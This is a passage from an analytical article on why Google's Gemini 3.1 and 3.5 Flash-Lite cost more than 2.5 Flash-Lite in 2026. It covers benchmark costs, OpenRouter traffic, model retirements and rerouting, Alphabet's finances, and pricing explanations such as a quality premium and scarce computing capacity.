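| MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens | Finds details in a long text | 72.2% | 60.1% | 42.7% | 35.3% |
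| CharXiv, without tools | Answers questions about complex charts | 74.5% | 73.2% | 80.3% | 61.7% |

Whether 3.5 Flash-Lite is worth its higher price depends on the job. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro is 1.42 times that of 3.1 Flash-Lite. With equal token use, each solved problem would cost about 15% less on the newer model when input accounts for nearly all the cost, and about 18% more when output does. On the chart questions, the success rate barely changed, so a correct answer would cost between 18% and 64% more. But Artificial Analysis's measurements show that the two models use different numbers of tokens in agent work, so the saving on coding may not exist in practice.

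### Token use in the larger Flash models

Token use both raised and lowered the real cost of Google's larger Flash models. The list price of Gemini 3.5 Flash was three times that of 3 Flash, but in May Artificial Analysis found that it cost 5.5 times as much to run through the index, at $1,552. The newer model must have used considerably more tokens. It even cost more to test than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a higher list price, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*.

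Digital Matters reported in September, from Artificial Analysis data, that Gemini 3.6 Flash used 17% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash. Google also cut the output price by 17%, and together the two reductions lower the cost of output by about 31%. Artificial Analysis measured a smaller drop in the cost per task, about 18%, because the input price stayed the same. The two models had the same index score.

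The saving did not last in later versions. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 57% more to test than 3.7 Flash, according to Digital Matters, although their list prices are identical. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon also have the same price per token, but Zhang and colleagues found that Carbon used about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer on their circuit questions. Carbon had the highest score of all 73 models, so the extra tokens may have been worth paying for.

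### Why AI is getting cheaper but Flash-Lite is not

While Google was raising the price of Flash-Lite, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 a question.

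Both trends are real, because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model, from any company, that can reach a fixed score, while each new Flash-Lite is a more capable model sold under the same name. A developer who always buys the newest Flash-Lite is therefore paying for a rising score. The 13-fold fall benefits developers who need only a fixed score and keep switching to whichever model reaches it most cheaply.

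Google's prices have also fallen for a fixed level of quality, but much more slowly. Google described 3.1 Flash-Lite as similar to or better than 2.5 Flash, which had reached its final price nine months earlier. The new model's input price was 17% lower and its output price 40% lower. At Epoch AI's average rate of 47% a quarter, prices would have fallen by about 85% over the same period.

Part of the gap may come from how old the abilities are. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter when models first reach it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Models could already translate and sort text well before 2026, so the price of that work should be falling at the slower rate, which is still nearly a fivefold drop in a year.

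*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market rather than only the cheapest model at each score, using 21,024 published prices for 3,208 models. Prices for the same model fell by about 10% a year. Zhu estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 52% a year, but the cost of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The 52% estimate depends on the tests used to measure quality. Excluding tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it considerably, but hardly changed the ranking of models.

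An earlier paper, *The Price of Progress* (2025), similarly found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the tests on new models stayed flat or rose.

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 became the first model to score at least 90% on the circuit questions in *Razavi-Bench*, and its 150 answers cost $79.33 in total. By November, another model, Hy4, could reach that level for $4.77, a 17-fold drop in five months. But for any one question, the cost of a fully correct answer rose between 2025 and the second half of 2026, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

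In November, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the cheapest model to score at least 80% on that test. It did so for $2.73, a seventh of what the first model to reach that level had cost in February. Zhang and colleagues used prices from 10 November, when Google was selling 3.7 Flash at half price. If its cost doubles to about $5.46 when the offer ends on 31 December, it will cost more than Hy4, which scores higher.

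## What developers did when prices and models changed

Several businesses adopted Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite despite its higher price, mostly for its speed. It attracted considerable traffic on OpenRouter in spring 2026, but cheap models from other companies now get far more traffic there. Some developers had to switch models because Google shut down or rerouted the ones they were using. Existing users of 2.5 Flash-Lite can still call it through the Gemini API at $0.10/$0.40, so they have not had to pay the higher 2026 price.

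### The customers Google presented

Google named seven customers when it made 3.1 Flash-Lite generally available in May 2026. Gerstenhaber's post gives the most detail about Gladly, which runs customer service for retail brands. Flash-Lite handles millions of requests a week for Gladly across SMS, WhatsApp and Instagram. It selects tools, classifies messages and decides when a person should take over. About 95% of full replies arrive within 1.8 seconds, and 95% of classifications take less than a second. Artificial Analysis measured a delay of about eight seconds with reasoning on, so Gladly probably uses little or no reasoning.

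Gladly said its costs on 3.1 Flash-Lite were roughly 60% lower than those of "comparable thinking-tier models" with the same mix of tokens. This is consistent with list prices, which are 50% lower for Flash-Lite than for Gemini 3 Flash, 67% lower than for GPT-5.4 mini and 70% to 75% lower than for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Gladly would have paid 2.5 to 3.75 times as much per token for 3.1 Flash-Lite as for 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its saving was relative to other models, so it doesn't show whether the new Flash-Lite was worth more than the old one.

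Most of the other companies also mentioned speed. OffDeal's agent looks up financial figures for investment bankers during Zoom calls, and the company found no other model that was fast enough without losing quality. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, said Flash-Lite made its coding assistant more responsive. Ramp, a finance platform, uses it for high-volume features where delays matter. AlphaSense, a market research platform, praised the model's balance of speed, cost and performance.

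The remaining two customers use Flash-Lite to prepare work for other models. Astrocade lets people create games by describing them, and Flash-Lite checks the text and images in each request before the more elaborate agents start building. Astrocade also uses it to translate players' comments. Krea.ai uses it to expand a rough idea into a detailed prompt for an image generator.

Google chose these customers for its launch post, which was unlikely to include a company that had tried 3.1 Flash-Lite and gone back to 2.5. None of the seven says which model it used before. Their accounts are decent evidence that 3.1 Flash-Lite is fast enough for live products, but weak evidence that customers in general accepted the price.

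The price may also matter less to companies like these. A support reply with 3,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs 0.09 cents on 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 0.034 cents on its predecessor. The difference is $560 per million replies, which is small for a business that would otherwise pay people to answer.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes through its service. The table shows the available counts for Flash-Lite. The first three periods are approximate.

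| Period | Flash-Lite | Most-used model |
|---|---|---|
| One week, late 2025 | 2.5 Flash-Lite: 183 billion tokens (8th) | Grok Code Fast 1: 518 billion |
| One month, early 2026 | 2.5 Flash-Lite: 1.09 trillion (9th) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2.67 trillion |
| One week, spring 2026 | 3.1 Flash-Lite preview: 419 billion | – |
| One week, after 7 May 2026 | 3.1 Flash-Lite, stable version: 181 billion | – |
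| Week to 15 September 2026 | None in the top ten, so each below 2.43 trillion | GPT-5.6 Luna: 17.4 trillion |
| One week, November 2026 | None in the top ten, so each below 4.39 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two versions: 72.9 trillion |

The spring figure, from a copy of OpenRouter's page *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview*, is about 65% higher than the weekly average for 2.5 Flash-Lite a few months earlier. Developers were therefore willing to use the new model in volume at the higher price, though they had not necessarily left the old one. In two undated snapshots, 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked 12th for the week and the 3.1 preview ranked 21st. OpenRouter counted the preview separately from the stable version of 3.1, and some developers were still using the preview, so the stable version's lower figure doesn't indicate a decline.

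By September the only Google model in the top ten was Gemini 3.8 Flash, in tenth place, according to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026). In November no Google model made the top ten, and Chinese companies had seven of the ten places. OpenRouter's total for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was at least 16 times that of any Google model. Use of Flash-Lite could have grown tenfold even as it dropped down the ranking, because the tenth-ranked model processed 860 billion tokens a month in early 2026 and 18.5 trillion in November.

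Price alone does not explain which models grew. In early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash processed nearly twice as many tokens as 2.5 Flash-Lite at five times the input price. GPT-5.6 Luna led the ranking about seven weeks after OpenAI cut its price by 80%, and developers may well have been responding to the cut. But its successor, GPT-6 Luna, processed only 7.1 trillion tokens a week in November at half the input price, well under half of the older model's September total. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed ten times as many tokens as GPT-6 Luna despite a higher list price.

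DeepSeek's low price for repeated text may be part of the reason. Agents resend the same conversation at each step, so most of their input can come from the cache. DeepSeek's off-peak rate for cached tokens is less than a third of GPT-6 Luna's and about an eighth of 3.1 Flash-Lite's. Agents account for much of OpenRouter's traffic. Among apps that share their usage data, the four largest in September were a general-purpose agent called Hermes and the coding tools Claude Code, Kilo Code and Cline.

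OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens found a similar bias. *OpenRouter's State of AI*, XAGI Labs' digest of the study, reports that input tokens quadrupled in a year, mainly because of programming, and that the study found a "52% roleplay bias". Google also promotes Flash-Lite for code completion and coding agents, but its developer guide mainly lists jobs such as translation and data extraction. A ranking by tokens also gives a long coding session far more weight than a short listing check.

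Google probably ranks much higher by requests than by tokens. In one week of November, DeepSeek's models received 31.8% of text requests on OpenRouter, OpenAI's received 19.3%, and Google's were probably third with 13.6%. But no Google model was among the nine that OpenRouter named as most used that week in its 10,000-token category, where the short prompts are closer to Flash-Lite's usual work. GPT-6 Luna handled 311 million requests in that category and Claude Haiku 5.5 handled 107 million. Both cost $0.10/$0.50.

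OpenRouter's figures exclude requests that developers send directly to Google, and Google's direct customers probably respond less to price. Someone on OpenRouter can often change models by editing a name. A large company on Google Cloud may have a volume discount, a contract, rules about where its data goes, or a model it has fine-tuned on its own examples. The figures are therefore better evidence of where developers go when switching is easy than of how many customers Google lost.

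### What OpenRouter's customers paid

OpenRouter also publishes the average prices its customers pay after caching. In late November, they paid about $0.17 per million input tokens for 3.1 Flash-Lite at the Standard tier, compared with a list price of $0.25, and $0.07 for 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with a list price of $0.10. The newer model was therefore still about 2.6 times as expensive for input, close to the list-price ratio of 2.5.

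The half-price Flex tier accounted for only 14% of tokens on 3.1 Flash-Lite, 9% on 2.5 Flash-Lite and 14% on 3.5 Flash-Lite. Priority accounted for about 1% or less on each. One of the two Flex routes to 3.1 Flash-Lite started replying in 0.59 seconds, almost as quickly as Standard. The other took 17 seconds and was available only 89% of the time.

That route's unreliability is a good reason for some developers to avoid Flex, but habit is probably another. OpenRouter uses Flex only when a developer asks for it. Most customers either didn't know it could halve their bill or didn't think the saving was worth the risk.

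OpenRouter's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview* (2026) also recorded 7.38 billion input tokens and 367 million output tokens in one day. Input was about 95% of the total, close to the 94% in the example workload of listing checks. Thinking accounted for 81 million of the output tokens, or 22%, far below the 86% in the 300-token version of the example. At list prices and without caching, the day's traffic would have cost about $2,400, compared with $885 on 2.5 Flash-Lite.

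### The shutdown of Gemini 2.0

Google had already forced some customers of its low-cost models to switch models. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* first listed 5 February 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google later gave 31 March as the date for both 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. On 18 February, it announced a final date of 1 June. According to its release notes, Google shut both models down on 1 June and told developers to use 3.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite instead.

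When the shutdown date was still 31 March, a developer posted *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models* (EOL is end of life) on Google's developer forum, asking Google to keep the models for another 6 to 12 months or until it had a stable successor at a comparable price. The developer used 2.0 Flash to read text in images, extract data and write summaries, none of which needed thinking. The developer also objected that Google had dropped 2.5 Flash's lower rate for output without thinking.

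The developer's own accuracy tests gave another reason to stay. "Fine-tuned" here means the developer had trained the model further on examples of the task.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% |

The test covers one company's documents, and the post doesn't give their number. Still, the differences in accuracy could matter more than token prices. Moving from the fine-tuned 2.0 Flash to the fine-tuned 2.5 Flash-Lite would add 40 mistakes per thousand documents. If each correction took a minute and cost the 30 cents assumed for the listing checks, the total would be $12, compared with 10 cents for a thousand requests in the example workload on either model.

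The developer had planned to move to 2.5 Flash-Lite and then to a Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, accepting some loss of accuracy. But Google had scheduled 2.5 Flash-Lite's shutdown for July 2026 and had not announced a successor. Two developers replied. One had already moved to 2.5 Flash-Lite and complained that Google was withdrawing cheap models too quickly. The other warned that withdrawing them without an equivalent replacement would damage trust in Google's plans.

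Google's final shutdown date gave the developers two more months, far less than they had asked for. The stable version of 3.1 Flash-Lite came out 25 days before the shutdown. It cost $0.25 for input and $1.50 for output, while the developers had suggested $0.10 to $0.20 for input and $0.40 to $0.60 for output.

For the example workload, moving from 2.0 Flash to 3.1 Flash-Lite raised the monthly bill from $1,000 to $2,750. Google's other suggestion, 3.5 Flash, would have raised it to $16,500. A developer could avoid the increase by choosing 2.5 Flash-Lite, which cost the same as 2.0 Flash, although Google did not suggest it in the shutdown notice. Users of 2.0 Flash-Lite would have paid a third more by moving to 2.5 Flash-Lite.

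Google gave less time to users of preview models. On 10 March, a week after launching 3.1 Flash-Lite, it announced that it would shut down a September 2025 preview of 2.5 Flash-Lite on 31 March. It directed those developers to 3.1 Flash-Lite as well, although it still sold the stable version of 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Google closed the preview of 3.1 Flash-Lite 18 days after releasing the stable version. The price was the same, but switching could still cause problems. A business customer wrote on Google's developer forum that its system used the model's output as a strict basis for decisions, so even small changes in the answers posed a serious risk. Such a customer has to test the new version before using it.

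### Rerouting in late 2026

When Google retires a model on its business platform, requests for that model typically return an error. In October 2026, Google began rerouting requests for some retired Flash models on the Gemini API to newer models so that programs could keep running. On 8 October, it began sending 3.5 Flash requests to 3.6 Flash. At 3.6 Flash's introductory price, the example bill would fall from $16,500 to $7,875 until the end of December.

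On 1 December Google also began rerouting requests for two 2.5 models it had deprecated a month earlier. Requests for 2.5 Flash now go to 3.5 Flash-Lite, and requests for 2.5 Pro go to 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's copy of the notes, Google bills these requests at the new model's rates. The table uses Google's list prices and assumes the new model uses as many tokens as the old one.

| Example workload | Monthly bill before | December 2026 | From January 2027 |
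|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite, no thinking | $3,650 | $3,650 | $3,650 |
| 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite, 300 thinking tokens | $11,150 | $11,150 | $11,150 |
| 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, no thinking | $15,000 | $7,875 | $15,750 |
| 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, 300 thinking tokens | $45,000 | $19,125 | $38,250 |

Developers who move from 2.5 Flash pay the same price for text at every service tier. The audio price falls 70%, from $1.00 to $0.30 per million tokens, so sending an hour of recorded speech costs 3.6 cents instead of 12. Search can become more expensive for developers who use it lightly, because the 2.5 models had a larger free allowance.

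For users of 2.5 Pro, the bill drops sharply in December and then doubles in January, when the introductory price of 3.8 Flash ends. From then on, they pay less than they did for 2.5 Pro if their output, including thinking, exceeds a tenth of their input, because the full price of 3.8 Flash is $0.25 higher for input but $2.50 lower for output. Without thinking, the listing checks produce slightly less output than that, so their bill rises by 5%. Prompts of more than 200,000 tokens become 40% to 50% cheaper, because 2.5 Pro had a surcharge for them and 3.8 Flash does not.

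All these results could change if the models use more or fewer thinking tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite uses minimal thinking by default, which should help former users of 2.5 Flash who never changed the setting. Each additional 100 thinking tokens per request after the switch would add $2,500 to the monthly bill. On 3.8 Flash, the saving in the last row disappears starting in January if the model uses 390 thinking tokens per request instead of 300.

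Google does warn that switching between two more expensive models can raise costs even though the token price stays the same. From 15 December, it will reroute Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, which can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks.

Rerouting also doesn't guarantee that an old program will work. The new models use thinking levels instead of the token budgets that developers could set on 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. Google removed the settings that controlled how random the answers are, and developers can no longer write the beginning of an answer for the model to continue. Programs that rely on these features need changes.

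Some business customers can't use the replacement, even though the text price is unchanged. One company that must process its data in Canada explained its problem in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*. Google Cloud offers regional processing for 3.5 Flash-Lite only in the United States and the European Union.

### Who can still use 2.5 Flash-Lite

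Google did not reroute 2.5 Flash-Lite, which its notes of 1 December describe as "not deprecated" and still available through the Gemini API. Since 18 September, however, it has limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. Google said this would preserve enough capacity for existing and new applications, and directed new projects to 3.5 Flash-Lite or 3.8 Flash.

The retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is less clear on Google's business platform. In spring 2026, Google Cloud moved the date to 16 October. By May, its lifecycle page had changed this to "not before October 16, 2026". A customer later found a date of 20 October there, while the Gemini API's own page still listed no shutdown date. The customer asked Google to explain the difference in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, and pointed out that the batch service did not support fine-tuned Gemini 3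 models, which left no equivalent for the customer's fine-tuned 2.5 Flash-Lite.

What happened after October is uncertain. In late November, OpenRouter could obtain 2.5 Flash-Lite only through AI Studio, but 3.1 Flash-Lite through Google's business platform as well. This suggests that Google had restricted the older model on the business platform. However, Google Cloud still listed a price for it, and the Canadian customer had received notice that 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October. Existing business customers may therefore have kept some access to 2.5 Flash-Lite too.

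Customers who can keep using the old model don't have to pay the 2026 prices, which matters when describing those prices as an increase. The table shows the lowest bill for the example workload on a Gemini model that can write text, at Standard prices and with no thinking tokens.

| Customer | Lowest monthly bill in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing user of 2.5 Flash-Lite on the Gemini API | $1,000, unchanged |
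| Former user of 2.0 Flash-Lite who moved to 2.5 Flash-Lite in June | $1,000, up from $750 |
| New Gemini API customer since 18 September | $2,750 on 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| User of 2.5 Flash-Lite on Google's business platform | $1,000 if access continues, otherwise $2,750 |

A new marketplace therefore pays $1,750 more a month than an established competitor doing the same checks on 2.5 Flash-Lite. The competitor could lose that advantage, because Google has promised to serve the 2.5 models only "until further notice".

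## Google's costs, accounts and stated aims

Google doesn't publish Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's running costs, parameter count or profit. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports how many tokens developers use, what Google Cloud earns and its own spending on data centres, and its executives discuss costs and capacity with investors every quarter. Based on this evidence, higher running costs probably explain only a small part of the March price increase. More likely, Google charged extra for a better model while it was short of computing capacity.

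### Google Cloud's growth

Developers' use of Google's models through its APIs more than quadrupled in the year to October 2026, and Google Cloud's revenue doubled. In the table, operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, and free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending. The last two columns cover all of Alphabet.

| Quarter | API tokens per minute | Cloud revenue | Cloud operating margin | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
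|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | About $15 billion | About 24% | $24.0 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 10 billion | $17.7 billion | 30.1% | $27.9 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | $20.0 billion | 32.9% | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion | $24.8 billion | 35.6% | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | Nearly 32 billion | $30.7 billion | 36.2% | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

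The token counts come from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), which collected them from Alphabet's quarterly results. The Cloud figures come from Alphabet's earnings calls, S&P Global (2026) and, for the latest quarter, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

Alphabet doesn't break the token count down by model, so the count can't show whether developers accepted Flash-Lite's higher price. Agents that resend a long conversation at every step also increase the count.

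Flash-Lite is too cheap to have much effect on these accounts. Google's API processes 32 billion tokens a minute. If all of that traffic ran on 3.1 Flash-Lite at list price, with the example workload's mix of input and output, it would bring in about $1.4 billion a quarter. That is less than 5% of Google Cloud's revenue, and Flash-Lite handles only part of the traffic.

Google Cloud's margin is a poor guide to Flash-Lite's because the division also rents out servers, sells office software and, since March, has owned the security company Wiz. The margin also leaves out most of what Google spent to create the models it sells, because Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models separately. Alphabet's shared AI research costs rose 71% to $7.7 billion in the third quarter.

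On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Ron Josey of Citi asked what was driving the margin and suggested demand and perhaps pricing. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, credited revenue growth and efficient operations and did not mention pricing.

Google Cloud's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has not yet counted as revenue, was $155 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). It reached $240 billion at the end of the year, $462 billion in March 2026 and $514 billion in June. In April, Ashkenazi expected just over half of the March total to become revenue within two years. Part of the increase came from orders for Google's AI chips, and Google needs more data centres to fulfil much of the rest.

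### Capital spending and cash

Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on data centres, servers and other equipment in 2025. A month before it launched 3.1 Flash-Lite, it told investors to expect spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that by October the company had raised its 2026 forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion and planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2027.

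This spending pushed free cash flow below zero in the second quarter of 2026, and it fell further in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, traced part of the third-quarter shortfall to other causes, including tax payments, bills customers had not yet paid and a build-up of inventory. Such changes in assets and liabilities used $17.4 billion of cash. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion.

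Alphabet covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, after announcing in June that it had raised $84.8 billion in equity.

A shortage of cash does not explain the March price well. Free cash flow was still $24.6 billion in the quarter before the launch. Executives already knew that capital spending would roughly double, but Flash-Lite could do little to pay for it. Even the $1.4 billion in the calculation above, which assumes Flash-Lite handles every API token, would cover less than 3% of one quarter's capital spending.

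The spending could still affect later prices through depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the cost of a server over its working life. Depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, up 49% from a year earlier. Thomas Monteiro, an Investing.com analyst quoted by Wheatley, said AI spending had begun to reduce Alphabet's profits as well as its cash, and that the pressure would grow.

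### Serving costs and Google's chips

Google's total costs are rising because it is running far more AI, but each piece of work costs less. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 4 February, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the company had cut Gemini's serving unit costs by 78% over 2025. He attributed the reduction to changes in the models, greater efficiency and better utilisation (fewer idle chips).

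Pichai did not say what the unit was or give a figure for Flash-Lite. If he meant the average cost per token, part of the fall could have come from a shift towards smaller models. The cost of running any one model would then have fallen by less than 78%.

Pichai's later statements were about Search. In April he said Google had reduced the cost of its core AI responses by more than 30% since moving them to Gemini 3. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said responses in AI Mode, the chatbot version of Search, cost less than at any time since its launch.

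Part of Google's cost advantage comes from its tensor processing units (TPUs), chips it designs for AI. Google doesn't have to pay another chip company's profit margin on them, and its engineers can design the chips and models to suit each other. Google also buys Nvidia chips and doesn't disclose which chips run Flash-Lite.

In April 2026 Google introduced separate TPUs for training models and for serving them. Pichai said the serving chip, TPU 8i, delivers 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. If Flash-Lite got the full improvement, the hardware cost of each token would fall by about 44%.

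Google also gives up income whenever it uses a TPU for Flash-Lite, because it could rent the chip to a cloud customer or sell it. Suppose a chip rents for $4 an hour and processes 10 million Flash-Lite tokens in that time. Flash-Lite must earn at least 40 cents per million tokens to match the rent, even if electricity and wear cost only 10 cents. If strong demand raises the rent to $6, the break-even price rises to 60 cents, although the chip costs no more to run.

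These alternatives have become more valuable. Google now sells TPU systems for customers' own data centres, and Alphabet said those sales contributed meaningfully to revenue growth in the third quarter. Lower serving costs therefore don't have to lead to a lower price for Flash-Lite.

### What executives said about Flash and Flash-Lite

Executives have talked about cost-efficient models much more than about specific prices. In April Pichai mentioned "our cost efficient Flash models" among the options the Gemini 3.1 series gave developers. In May, when Google made 3.1 Flash-Lite generally available, Gerstenhaber wrote a post emphasising speed and customers' savings compared with larger models.

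On 22 July, the day after Google released 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Pichai called both models cost effective and highly efficient. He said there was "tons of demand" for the Flash series because it "hits the sweet spot of performance and cost". He did not mention that Google had tripled the price of its newest Flash model two months earlier, that it had cut Flash's output price by 17% the day before, or that the new Flash-Lite was more expensive than the old one.

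Demand could be strong after a price increase because customers valued the better model or because many were still using cheaper versions. Pichai's comment is consistent with either explanation, but it suggests he saw no general problem with the price of Flash.

### Higher running costs

Higher running costs could be the main reason for the March price only if 3.1 Flash-Lite used several times as much computing as 2.5 Flash-Lite. The example workload costs customers 2.75 times as much on the new model. If Google earned the same percentage margin on both models and its 78% saving applied fully to Flash-Lite, the new model would need 12.5 times as much computing per request to account for that increase.

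That figure is probably too high, because Google set the price of 2.5 Flash-Lite in June 2025, about halfway through the year. If unit costs fell at a steady rate, they fell by about 53% in the second half. The new model would then need about six times as much computing. Google could have built such a model, but only by giving up much of the low-cost design that Flash-Lite is sold for.

The two models' speeds are weak evidence against such a large increase. The Decoder found 3.1 Flash-Lite about as fast as 2.5 Flash-Lite at launch, and a model that does six times as much work per token would normally be slower on the same chips. But Google could have made up the difference with newer hardware, or by having each group of chips serve fewer customers at once.

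SemiAnalysis put the hardware cost of running OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on an H100 at 3.6 to 5.5 cents per million tokens, for a mix of input and output for which Google charges 39 cents on 3.1 Flash-Lite. If Google were only covering its costs, Flash-Lite's hardware would have to cost about 7 to 11 times as much per token. Flash-Lite may well cost more to run, since it accepts audio and video and has a much longer context window, but a sevenfold difference still seems large for a model that Google sells for routine bulk work.

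Google also kept the price at $0.25/$1.50 after introducing TPU 8i. Keeping the price would be surprising if Google set prices by adding a fixed margin to its costs. But Google rarely changes a model's price after launch, which may be the only reason this one stayed the same.

Higher costs may explain part of the price increase, particularly for output. The model keeps information about all the earlier tokens in memory and rereads it for each new one, so tokens late in a long answer cost more to generate than early ones. The same list price has to cover both long reasoning and 50-token verdicts, so if Google expected developers to use more thinking, it had a reason to raise the output price faster than the input price.

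The half-price Batch and Flex tiers give only a rough idea of Google's costs. Google can run this work on chips that would otherwise be idle, so it can profit at half price even if that price doesn't cover the full cost of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic also discount batch work by 50%. Three companies with different models and hardware are unlikely to save exactly the same share, so the discount looks more like an industry convention than a measure of cost.

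### A higher price for a better model

A company can charge more for a better product even if it costs no more to make. This works best if the company also keeps selling an older version to buyers who want only a low price. Suppose two customers each have the example workload. A small forum would pay up to $1,200 a month for either Flash-Lite model. A support company would pay up to $1,200 for the old model and $3,000 for the new one, because the new model's output needs fewer corrections.

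| What Google sells | Who buys | Google's monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New model only, at $1,200 | Both customers | $2,400 |
| New model only, at $2,750 | Support company | $2,750 |
| Old model at $1,000 and new model at $2,750 | The forum buys the old model and the support company the new one | $3,750 |

With both models on sale, the support company still prefers the new one, which gives it $250 more in value than it pays, compared with $200 for the old model. Google earns the most from this combination, although the example assumes no difference in running costs.

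Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin develop a more general version of this idea in their 2025 paper *The Economics of Large Language Models*. They assume a single seller that pays for each token it processes and offers several versions of a model. Its customers differ in how much they value their tasks and how sensitive they are to errors. The most profitable menu can be a set of two-part tariffs, each with a fixed fee plus a price for use, with higher markups for heavier users.

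Google's public price list is simpler than the paper's tariffs, with no fixed fee and the same standard token price for small and large customers. Large Google Cloud contracts, with negotiated discounts and spending commitments, are closer to those tariffs. The paper also assumes a single seller, which fits Flash-Lite badly because developers can often move to another company's model. That assumption is more realistic for businesses that have a Google Cloud contract or a model fine-tuned on their own data. The paper's useful result for Flash-Lite is that a large price difference between two versions doesn't require a large difference in cost.

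In March, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost exactly half as much as Gemini 3 Flash and one eighth as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, for both input and output. The costs of running three models of different sizes are unlikely to differ by such round ratios, so Google probably chose the prices partly to keep its products clearly separated.

The new model also scored well above 2.5 Flash-Lite in Artificial Analysis's tests. Google said the new model matched or beat 2.5 Flash, and it cost less, so 2.5 Flash customers had a reason to switch. Customers who were satisfied with 2.5 Flash-Lite's quality could stay with that model.

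It is less clear whether Google planned to keep 2.5 Flash-Lite on sale. It originally scheduled the model's shutdown for July, and in June it steered users of the 2.0 models to more expensive replacements. It now offers the low price only to existing users, so it seems to have kept that price mainly to avoid disrupting them.

Charging for quality also explains why Google raised the price again with 3.5 Flash-Lite, which did much better on agent tasks. It doesn't explain why Google kept both Flash-Lite prices the same after OpenAI and Anthropic cut theirs to $0.10/$0.50. A seller can charge extra for quality only while customers can't get similar quality elsewhere for less. By autumn Google was relying on differences such as audio input, or on customers who found switching inconvenient.

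### Scarce computing capacity

Google was short of computing capacity before it set the March price. On 4 February Pichai said demand was exceptionally strong and that he expected supply to be constrained throughout the year. He said computing capacity was executives' biggest worry, because of limits on power, land and supplies. In April he said Google Cloud would have earned more if it could have met demand. Supply was still constrained in July.

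When a company can't serve everyone, it can raise the price until some customers leave or use less. How well this works depends on how strongly customers respond to the increase. In their 2025 paper *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng estimated that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models was just above one, meaning that a 1% price increase reduces use by slightly more than 1%.

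If the elasticity were 1.1 at every price, raising one model's price by a factor of 2.75 would reduce its use by about two thirds and its revenue by only about 10%. Google could then use most of that model's capacity for something else and would probably earn more in total. The estimate is for the short run, before many customers have had time to rebuild their software around another model, and it may not hold for such a large increase. Existing Flash-Lite customers also didn't have to pay the new price, so the increase mostly affected new projects and customers who chose to switch.

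Several of Google's other decisions make sense if capacity was scarce. The Flex and Priority tiers, introduced four weeks after the launch, encourage developers to move less urgent work to quieter times. Google also limits how much API customers can use, and raises those limits as their accounts get older and their total spending grows. When it restricted the 2.5 models to existing users in September, it said the aim was to preserve capacity.

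The Gemini app changed in a similar way. According to Rijo, free users have had access only to Flash-Lite, not Flash or Pro, since 9 October. Google gave no reason in its help pages, but the app has more than a billion monthly users, so moving the free ones to a smaller model probably saves a lot of computing.

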